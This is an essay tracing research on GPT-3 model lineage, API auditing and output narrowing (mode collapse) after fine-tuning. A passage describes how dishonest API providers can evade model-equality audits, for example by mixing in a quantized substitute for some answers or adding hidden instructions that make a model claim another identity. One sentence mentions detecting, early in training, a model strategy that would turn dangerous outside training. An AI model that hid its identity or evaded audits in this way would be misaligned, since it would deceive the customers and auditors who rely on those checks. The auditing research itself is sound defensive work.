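The likely explanation is that GPT-3 uses the same list of tokens as GPT-2 but was trained on different text. These strings were common enough in GPT-2's training text to get their own tokens, but were probably almost absent from GPT-3's, which was more carefully selected. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which starts out random and changes as the model is trained on text containing the token. If a token almost never appears in training, its embedding should stay close to its random starting value, and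 might happen to resemble that of an unrelated word.

Nobody has confirmed the whole explanation. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the tokens because they lay near the centre of the embeddings, but their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reports that in the largest GPT-2 model the tokens tend to lie as far from the centre as possible.

janus reasoned that models with the same random start should share these odd responses, and that models with different starts should not. A fine-tuned model begins with its base model's weights, and the example answers would hardly ever contain such a token, so fine-tuning should leave the response largely in place. The test therefore had two steps. janus put " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a prompt and looked for a next token that the fine-tuned model strongly favoured. Then janus looked up the probability that each of five base models gave the same token after the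 same prompt. If one of them gave it far more than the others did, that model was probably the parent.

| Fine-tuned model | Favoured token | Its own probability | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | dis | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.003% | 0.04% | 32.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | 99.84% | 0.06% | 0.003% | 0.005% | 0.003% | 32.74% |
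| text-curie-001 | Go | 11.91% | 0.0006% | 0.0008% | 2.79% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| text-babbage-001 | An | 65.17% | 0.17% | 0.46% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| text-ada-001 | Re | 24.43% | 0.30% | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| text-davinci-001 | inc | 67.23% | 0.0001% | 0.016% | 0.0004% | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | e | 22.75% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |

The result for text-davinci-002 is hard to attribute to chance. The model reliably gave "disperse" in place of the string, and code-davinci-002 assigned that word's first token, "dis", about 850 times the probability that davinci did. The match between text-curie-001 and curie is nearly as clear, with curie leading the next candidate by a factor of almost 400.

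The other matches are much weaker. ada gave text-ada-001's token only 1.5 times the probability that davinci did, and a commenter thought the pair should not count as a solid success. babbage led by 2.5 times for text-babbage-001, and janus accepted the match. But babbage led by the same factor for text-davinci-001, where janus reported that no base model scored particularly highly. Always picking the highest score would have made babbage the parent of text-davinci-001. davinci, the parent its name suggests, came third. For davinci-instruct-beta, the five candidates' scores were too close to choose between them.

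### What the token test established

The expected base model came first in five of the seven cases, which would happen by pure luck about once in 200 attempts. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because janus varied the prompt. janus only asked three models to repeat the string, but for the other four also supplied the first words of the reply, in two different wordings. janus did not explain these choices, and someone who tries several wordings and reports the one that works will find more matches than luck alone would predict.

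Another commenter praised the work but asked for false-positive and false-negative rates, measured on models whose history the tester knows. janus had not measured either. Measuring them would require many base models and their fine-tuned versions, including some whose parent is not among the candidates, with the prompt and threshold fixed in advance. Without such a study, nobody can say how far ahead of the others the top candidate must be to count as a match.

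The strongest result only confirmed the index, so it was more useful as a check on the method than as new information. The test could not identify the parents of text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, the two models whose parents OpenAI had not named and whose names left room for doubt.

text-davinci-003 is a partial exception, because the index had left its starting model open. code-davinci-002 gave "dis" and "dist", the first token of "distribute", almost equal probabilities. text-davinci-002 had settled on one and text-davinci-003 on the other. text-davinci-002 gave "dist" a probability of about 4 in a billion, so if OpenAI had started from that model, PPO would have had to raise the token from there to near certainty, on a prompt that was very probably not in the training data. In the KL-penalized objective, counting each word as a complete answer, that takes a difference in reward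 of about 26 times β. A start from code-davinci-002, or from some other model fine-tuned on it, is easier to believe. This is still an inference from one odd prompt.

janus had a safety purpose in mind. A collaborator had proposed using strange inputs to detect, early in training, whether a model had learned a strategy that would turn dangerous outside training, so that the developer could stop in time. A commenter objected that the test told base models apart by differences in their random starts, which may have nothing to do with how the models behave in the ways that matter.

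The method was also fragile. Rumbelow and Watkins noted that by 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT so that it no longer reacted to the tokens, though the models in the Playground still did.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer who pays for a named model usually wants to know whether the answers come from that model, which is a simpler question than what the model was derived from. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the customer's question as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects one set of answers from the API and another from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights, and tests whether both could have come from the same probability distribution.

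Their preferred test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then combines three averages:

distance = (matches within set 1) + (matches within set 2) − 2 × (matches between the sets)

If the sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. For one-word answers from models A and B of the colour table, the average match rate is 0.375 within A, 0.961 within B and 0.495 between them, so the distance is 0.346. To judge whether a distance is too large to be luck, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and count how often these are at least as far apart as the real sets.

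In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The differences were either a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text, or quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization. It had at least 75% power to distinguish any two of 13 models, and it usually detected fine-tuning of only 42 steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested with Wikipedia prompts.

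In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and sample answers from one of them were noticeably less varied than the original model's. This is the kind of difference janus had seen between text-davinci-002 and davinci. The test cannot show whether it came from a lower temperature, altered weights or something else.

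### Providers that mix models, and honest providers that differ

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. One way is to use a substitute model for only some of the answers. When a quantized copy supplied 20% of them, the equality test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. Classifiers had been about 98% accurate at telling different models' writing apart in earlier work, but they scored around 50%, the same as guessing, at telling a model from its quantized copy. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because a provider can add a hidden instruction to claim another identity.

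*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied equality testing to three "shadow" APIs, services that claim to offer the official models, and found answers that differed significantly from the official ones, including for GPT-5. It warns that passing the test does not prove that a service provides the official model, since the test covers only the answers collected.

Even providers that serve the right model use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, often without documenting them, and each of these settings changes the answers. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference may therefore accuse an honest provider of serving a different model.

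*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tried to allow for this. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each API answer is under that copy, compared with the copy's own answers. The auditor then finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch, counts the answers that are still very unlikely at that temperature, and compares the count with a threshold. The threshold, set using many legitimate configurations, is between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers. In 2022, janus had asked a rougher version of the same question by trying to undo text-davinci-002's narrowness with a higher temperature.

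With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost under $0.16 in requests and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. In the same comparison, the equality test never detected a 10% substitution, and neither did the method of *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each API answer among answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. Mei and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on short answers, and required the older tests to tolerate a wider range of honest settings than their designers had planned for, so the zero detection rates mostly reflect that requirement rather than how the tests perform in their original use.

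The new test also has limitations. With long answers, it had at most 7% power to detect the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. One endpoint's provider documents that it adds its own instructions, and the test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

All of this requires the auditor to run the advertised model, and nobody outside OpenAI could run text-davinci-002. An auditor of a closed model can compare the API only with another service or with the API's own earlier answers. This can show whether the model has changed, but not whether it was the advertised one to begin with.

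### Watching one endpoint for changes

Log-probabilities make that comparison very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because providers process requests in batches and on different machines. The test therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods.

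One study made 290 altered versions of five open models, some fine-tuned for a single step, and measured how well each method separated the altered versions from the originals. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One token with log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
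| Equality test on text | 0.670 | $146 |

The team then watched 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The team had no ground truth, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Two of the providers it asked did not reply, and two declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its text output alone. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method uses prompts on which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the model then has a large effect on how often each token appears. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and a change raises one of them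 by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5, too small a shift to notice. At 0.01, it moves to 88–12.

The auditor finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. Chauvin and colleagues tried the approach on 131 endpoints and report accuracy close to the log-probability method's, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests. An alarm from either method means that something about the service changed, which could be the weights, the instructions or only the hardware.

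### Same answers, different training

None of these tests can show how a developer trained a model. In the idealized case, repeated filtering and imitation can produce exactly the same output probabilities as RLHF, so even an auditor with unlimited answers from a model trained each way could not tell which was which. Real models would differ slightly, but an outsider could link those differences to a training method only by comparing many models whose training history was known, and OpenAI's API did not offer them in 2022.

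Better proof of a model's identity would not close this gap. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove to a distant user which program and weights are running. In their trial, this reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. The method works only if the provider takes part. With such proof in 2022, a customer could have known that the same weights answered every request to text-davinci-002, but the proof would have contained no information about FeedME.

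### When log-probabilities disappear

janus's test could not have worked on text alone for the smaller models. janus had first tried to match them by reading their completions and could not tell. Log-probabilities gave the comparison of ada, at 0.30%, with davinci, at 0.20%, almost for free. To separate those two figures by counting tokens in sampled text, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a researcher would need about 46,000 completions from each model.

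Cai and colleagues reported that by March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock service returned no log-probabilities. OpenAI still returned up to 20 per token. In September 2025, it began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there more expensive.

Providers have a commercial reason not to disclose model sizes. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a forum post, explains how Finlayson and colleagues used token probabilities to estimate the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. A model's raw scores for tens of thousands of tokens can vary in only as many independent directions as the model is wide, so someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count the directions to find the width. By the post's estimate, this width would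 fit a model of about 7 billion parameters, or three to four times that if only part of the model handled each token. Unlike EleutherAI's earlier method of estimating sizes, this one did not require published scores from known models.

The post predicted that laboratories would remove the features that made the estimate possible. One of them was logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers had used it to reconstruct the full set of probabilities from the few that the API showed. Several large providers have since removed or restricted logit bias.

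## March 2023 to 2026: whether RLHF or supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs

Explaining why text-davinci-002's outputs were so narrow requires comparing models whose training differs in a known way. From late November 2022, customers could make a rough comparison on OpenAI's API between text-davinci-002, a FeedME model, and text-davinci-003, a PPO model. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, where janus had worked on the original post, tried janus's prompts on both models and published the results as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*.

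### The re-test

The Conjecture team treated mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its next token. Two of the team's four main prompts came from janus's post. One was a question-and-answer exchange about a random integer between 0 and 100, and the other was a conversation in which a person asks an AI assistant to think of one. The remaining two imitated a Python session and a command-line session about to print a random number. The API did not report every token's probability, so the team used error bars to show the highest entropy that the unreported probabilities could produce.

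On the first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not share text-davinci-002's preference for 97. text-davinci-002 appeared to collapse on both of janus's prompts, but across all four prompts the team saw no consistent tendency for the base model to have higher entropy. This is less surprising given that janus had already found that a Python session restored text-davinci-002's variety.

The first version of the post used davinci as the "base model." OpenAI's index had named code-davinci-002 as the base model more than three months earlier, but the team learned of the mistake from commenters. It then ran the prompts on code-davinci-002 and made that model its main comparison. Most of the observations held, but the most striking one, that davinci had by far the lowest entropy of the three models on one prompt, became much weaker. text-davinci-002 also seemed not to answer that prompt with a number,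 so its entropy there is almost unknown.

The team then used this result to question janus's suspicion about FeedME, that samples from RLHF models had passed their narrowness on to text-davinci-002. It argued that because text-davinci-003 did not collapse on these prompts, samples from RLHF models generally do not show collapse, and something else in text-davinci-002's training probably caused its narrowness. This is a lot to infer from one RLHF model, especially one that OpenAI released eight months after text-davinci-002.

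### How much the KL penalty protects

The team's explanation was the KL penalty, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks. In a footnote, they sketched an argument that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in entropy, but warned that the constants might be too large for the bound to matter.

At β = 0.05, the value OpenAI used in its summarization work, the penalty can be so weak that a slight preference makes one answer nearly certain. Suppose the reward for "blue" is only 0.2 higher than for the other colours, which means people choose "blue" over another colour just 55% of the time. The optimum for model A in the colour table then gives "blue" a probability of 98%.

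The post also described the KL penalty as holding the model close to the base model. In OpenAI's procedure, however, PPO starts from the SFT model, so the penalty preserves whatever variety remains after supervised fine-tuning. A member of the team said in the comments that Anthropic's 2022 paper on RLHF mentions in passing that the penalty might be completely irrelevant. If so, it cannot be the mechanism the post proposed.

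### Sameness that next-token entropy misses

One commenter on the re-test accepted the measurements but still thought janus was right about the phenomenon. The commenter wrote that anyone who generated more than a few poems with text-davinci-003 would find that it refused to write kinds that text-davinci-002 or davinci produced easily. In a few hours recently spent generating Japanese waka, the commenter got no usable poems from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and even changed forms. The commenter's impression was that davinci's outputs were the most diverse, followed by text-davinci-002's and then text-davinci-003's.

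One user recalled being surprised by the claim that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, because text-davinci-003 seemed so much more collapsed. Another participant pointed out that janus had made and corrected the claim before text-davinci-003 came out, so hindsight had coloured part of the user's account.

The commenter's objection to the measure is stronger. As janus's attractors had already suggested, a model can have several ways to continue at every point and still always reach the same ending. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of twenty points in a story. Its entropy is 1 bit at each of those points, and it can write about a million texts, all of which may end at the same wedding party.

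The commenter proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which should be close together for texts with similar meanings. The Conjecture team had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up because it placed similar completions far apart.

After the team wrote its post, OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, which showed that RLHF had damaged the model's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The team added a note accepting this as a case of RLHF models having lower entropy. The team kept two narrower claims, that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than readers of the forum believed and that it knew of no strong argument why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

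### 4,374 stories

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) compared whole texts. Hamilton had davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the 2023 chat model, each write 1,458 stories at a temperature of 1. The prompts combined three kinds of story with different descriptions of the audience and of the storyteller's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender. Hamilton then used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by their vocabulary, to see whether stories by supposedly different narrators resembled one another.

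The program found no coherent topic for most stories by davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, but many of gpt-3.5-turbo's stories fell into tight groups, one marked by the words "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of which narrator the prompt described.

Hamilton concluded that successive versions of GPT-3 suffer from increasing mode collapse, but the stories support this only for the last version. davinci-instruct-beta was fine-tuned only on demonstrations and text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, yet the two looked much alike on this measure. The result therefore does not link the repetition to RLHF, and it conflicts somewhat with the waka poet's impression of text-davinci-003. The comparison also included neither a base model nor text-davinci-002.

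Hamilton's paper shows some of the confusion of 2022. It gives all three models 175 billion parameters, although OpenAI had published no size for the two newer ones. It also states that, to Hamilton's knowledge, nobody had reported mode collapse in large language models in the literature. janus had posted about it on a forum fifteen months earlier.

### Adding reinforcement learning to a known model

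The studies of OpenAI's models were all limited because nobody outside the company knew exactly how the models differed. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own. They started with LLaMA, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and applied PPO to the SFT model with β = 0.05. Any difference between the SFT and RLHF models therefore came from the reinforcement learning step.

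For each of 500 posts, the RLHF model and the SFT model each wrote 16 summaries at a temperature of 1. Kirk and colleagues measured how many distinct word sequences the summaries contained, how far apart their embeddings lay, and how often one summary contradicted another. The RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much less varied than the SFT model's on the first two measures, but there was no meaningful difference on the third.

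Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, to test whether RLHF pushes a model towards one style regardless of the prompt, a hypothesis for which they cited janus. RLHF made these summaries more alike too, though the change was much smaller than for summaries of the same post. As a check, they had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best. The selected summaries were at least about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model's scoring alone did not explain the drop in variety. They called their result the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF training causes this kind of collapse.

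Kirk and colleagues' test of the KL penalty went against the Conjecture explanation. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, should have kept the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model, but it made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. They did not explain why.

GPT-4 rated the quality of the RLHF model's summaries above that of the SFT model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, a kind of text the RLHF model had not trained on. The human evidence for the news result is weak. On 25 articles, human judges preferred each model's summaries to the reference summaries 30% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 24% of the time for RLHF and 8% for SFT. In a separate experiment on following instructions, RLHF generalized better than SFT to unfamiliar multi-step requests.

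That experiment showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures were the reason, since these suit short outputs and are sensitive to length. Another possible explanation is that the instruction-following SFT model had already picked up an RLHF model's habits, because it was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003.

Kirk and colleagues showed that RLHF can narrow a model's outputs further than supervised fine-tuning does. They did not report the base model's output diversity, so their study does not show how much of it supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

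### From the base model onwards

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) filled that gap by testing Llama 3.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it. Three come from Tulu, an open recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It has the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. The fourth is Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

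West and Potts repeated the random-number test in a cleaner form, asking each model for a uniformly random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, with a slight preference for 7. The fine-tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were about ten times as far from an even distribution as the base model's, or more. Of the fine-tuned versions, the SFT model was the least biased and Llama-Instruct the most. Adjusting the temperature to account for differences in entropy did not remove the bias, as janus had found with text-davinci-002.

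When asked for ten numbers at once, the models spread their choices more evenly, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tulu versions were more even than the base model. They did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, but the fine-tuned models most often produced none.

West and Potts used games to measure how much being predictable hurts a model. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities and played the best reply. In a version of hide and seek, the program searched the spot the model was most likely to choose. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek.

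| Game and model size | Base | Tulu, SFT only | Tulu with DPO | Full Tulu | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8 billion | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70 billion | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide and seek, 8 billion | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| Hide and seek, 70 billion | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

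Supervised fine-tuning lowered all four scores, and DPO lowered them all again. DPO caused the larger drop in rock paper scissors, while supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop in hide and seek. At 70 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning lowered the hide and seek score by 45 points, and DPO lowered it by another 36. The last stage, reinforcement learning, changed the scores little.

### The same recipe on different data

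Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) asked whether such differences come from the training method or the training examples. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They had 13 of these models, each with 7 billion parameters, write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, then measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were.

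Two of the model lines, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, which they learned from about 2.3 million examples generated by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learned from a broader set of sources. In a third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

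| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In Think, supervised fine-tuning did nearly all the narrowing. Instruct's developers started from the Think model that had just finished supervised fine-tuning, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. Further supervised fine-tuning on broader data raised that to 62%, so the method can widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them.

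Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines when and how sharply a model's outputs lose diversity, though both lines end at a similar level. They compared existing models, which differ in more than their data, and left direct experiments on the data to future work.

The RL-Zero figure does not show that RLHF is harmless. The RL-Zero models were rewarded through checks such as whether a maths answer was correct, without a model of human preferences or a KL penalty. They also learned less, getting 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K right on the first try, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) does suggest a theoretical reason why such rewards might preserve variety, since in its simplified setting, also without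 a KL penalty, reinforcement learning produces a balanced distribution across answers.

The study supports the commenter who had distrusted next-token entropy. On a creative-writing task, the Think model scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54), so it told much the same story in many different words. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study of models trained in a controlled setup, also separates variety in single tokens from variety in whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

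Karouzos and colleagues also tested the argument that an assistant should be narrow when it knows the right answer, by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the diversity loss remained, so nearly all of the lost diversity had been among wrong answers. The remaining share was 57% to 64% on maths problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

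Genuine narrowing makes majority voting less useful, because voting over several attempts helps only if the attempts differ. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both got about 49% right. Voting over 16 attempts raised the RL-Zero model's score by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

### Raters' tastes and other models' habits

If the examples matter this much, part of the narrowing may come from the people and models that supply them. West and Potts had people compare four-line poems on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic, and a fine-tuned model wrote the most pleasant. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The study used only five poems per model on each topic, so the result is suggestive at best.

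*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related tendency called typicality bias, in which annotators systematically prefer familiar text, so the collapse starts in the data. It gives this as the rationale for Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the method works, fine-tuned models still contain much of the variety that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out.

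*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, found that a plain request for all possible answers did about as well as one that also asked for probabilities, or better. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 89.8% of the possible answers, the same request with probabilities added covered 84.3%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 68.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers at once.

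A model also doesn't simply reproduce the frequencies in its training examples. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions. One of the models was Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, or about 4%, contained any of the words. The paper could not explain the dominance of these stories by their frequency in either the pretraining or the fine-tuning data. It speculates that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content might be the cause, but leaves the question open.

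Narrowness can also pass from one model to another. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that so many researchers and companies use ChatGPT's output as training text that even models without RLHF end up imitating its collapse. Leike's answer left open whether this happened with FeedME, and the same question affects the newer experiments. The 62% loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, but some of the examples came from DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models used to teach Think, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

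### Which part of the 2022 claim stands

Fine-tuning does narrow a model's outputs. Two studies, one by West and Potts and the other by Karouzos and colleagues, compared fine-tuned models with their true base models, which janus had mostly been unable to do, and found much less variety in the fine-tuned models' numbers, games and stories.

RLHF cannot explain why text-davinci-002's outputs were narrow, because OpenAI did not train that model with reinforcement learning. No later experiment has shown what did cause it. The general claim that RLHF narrows models has better support now than it had in 2022, though most of that support comes from a single study. Only Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF in the strict sense, using PPO and a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and their clear result was on summaries from a fairly small model. DPO, the most similar method in the later studies, reduced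 variety a lot in Tulu and Instruct but little in Think.

The claim that RLHF is no worse than supervised fine-tuning also fails as a general rule, since it fits the Think models but conflicts with the summaries. Both methods can narrow a model's outputs, and which one narrows them more depends on what each method started with. It remains unknown whether supervised fine-tuning narrows a model by itself or mainly copies narrowness from the models that write its examples. An experiment could separate the two by fine-tuning one base model twice on answers of similar quality, once from models trained with reinforcement learning and once from models trained without it, but none of these studies did this.

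## 2023 to 2026: withdrawn and changing models, and what became of the findings

Any experiment to explain text-davinci-002's narrow outputs would need the model, which OpenAI shut down on 4 January 2024. By then, research on OpenAI's models had run into four problems. Some researchers had attributed a true observation to the wrong training method. Some had compared models that differed in more ways than they knew. Some had used a familiar model name in the API and reached a model that behaved differently from before. Others had studied a model that was no longer available, so nobody could repeat the published experiment.

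### True observations with the wrong cause

A measurement can be sound even if the researcher names the wrong cause. On a simulated die roll, text-davinci-002 gave six a probability of more than 73%, and this remained true after janus withdrew the claim that RLHF had produced the model's biases. A short correction was enough because the post described the prompts and commenters had checked some of the figures while the model was still running. The mistaken claim was also useful, since Kirk and colleagues took a hypothesis from the post and tested it on models whose training history was known.

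A mistaken finding about a model is harder to correct once the model has been withdrawn, as Sarkar (2026) found in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*. Sarkar repeatedly asked open models on one company's hosted service to break prompts down into rules and conditions, to see whether the answers agreed. A DeepSeek model returned nothing in 27 logged attempts, and an early version of the study called DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models "structurally inaccessible". Sarkar later noticed that the test program abandoned any request after 60 seconds and recorded it as a failed connection. Of 11 models that the service still offered, one needed 77.7 seconds to respond and would also have looked inaccessible. The service had by then retired the DeepSeek model, so Sarkar could withdraw the claim but could not establish whether the time limit had caused the failures.

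### Comparisons across a changed base model

To measure the effect of a model's size or training, a researcher needs two models that are otherwise alike. Wei and colleagues had compared text-davinci-002 with text-curie-001, and Kojima and colleagues had compared it with davinci, but text-davinci-002 came from a newer base model than either of those.

In the 2022 version of their implicature paper, Ruis and colleagues described text-davinci-001 as a model of 175 billion parameters. The later version, retitled *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, lists its size as unknown and relies only on the ranking of models by size within the 001 series. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy rose through that series from 57.6% for text-ada-001 to 66.1%, 71.3% and then 74.5% for text-davinci-001.

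If a researcher treats text-davinci-002 as the largest model in the series, as Wei and colleagues did, the benefit of size is distorted. With examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 79.6%, so the last step up in size appears to add 8.3 points rather than the actual 3.2. Without examples, the same substitution shrinks the gain from 3.3 points to 1.6. The benefit of that step can therefore look more than twice as large as it was, or about half as large, depending on the prompt.

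Reading the three davinci models as successive versions of one model causes a similar problem.

| Model | Training method | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 72.3% | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 70.6% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 71.2% | 79.7% | 83.6% |

With five examples, accuracy rose by 5.1 points between the two FeedME models and by 0.1 when the method changed to PPO. A researcher who believed that text-davinci-002 was OpenAI's first RLHF model on the API would have credited RLHF with the 5.1 points. The newer base model is a more likely cause, though OpenAI may also have used different fine-tuning examples. Scores also varied by one or two points with the wording of the prompt.

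In the last column, written-out reasoning lowered text-davinci-001's score by 7.2 points and raised text-davinci-002's by half a point, although the two models appear from their names to be the same size. Wei and colleagues claimed that the technique helps only models of around 100 billion parameters. The task here was different, and OpenAI published neither model's size, but the result makes it doubtful that size alone determines whether the technique works.

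### The same name, a different model

OpenAI offers many models both as dated snapshots, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and under an undated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which it can point to a newer snapshot. A script that uses the undated name may call a different model from one month to the next.

The best-known study of such changes is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Citing that study, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance at identifying prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions. ChatGPT also wrote fewer Python scripts that ran.

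Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Suppose a test contains only prime numbers, and the March model answers "prime" to every question. If an update makes it answer "not prime" every time, its score falls from 100% to zero, although it could not recognize primes before the update either.

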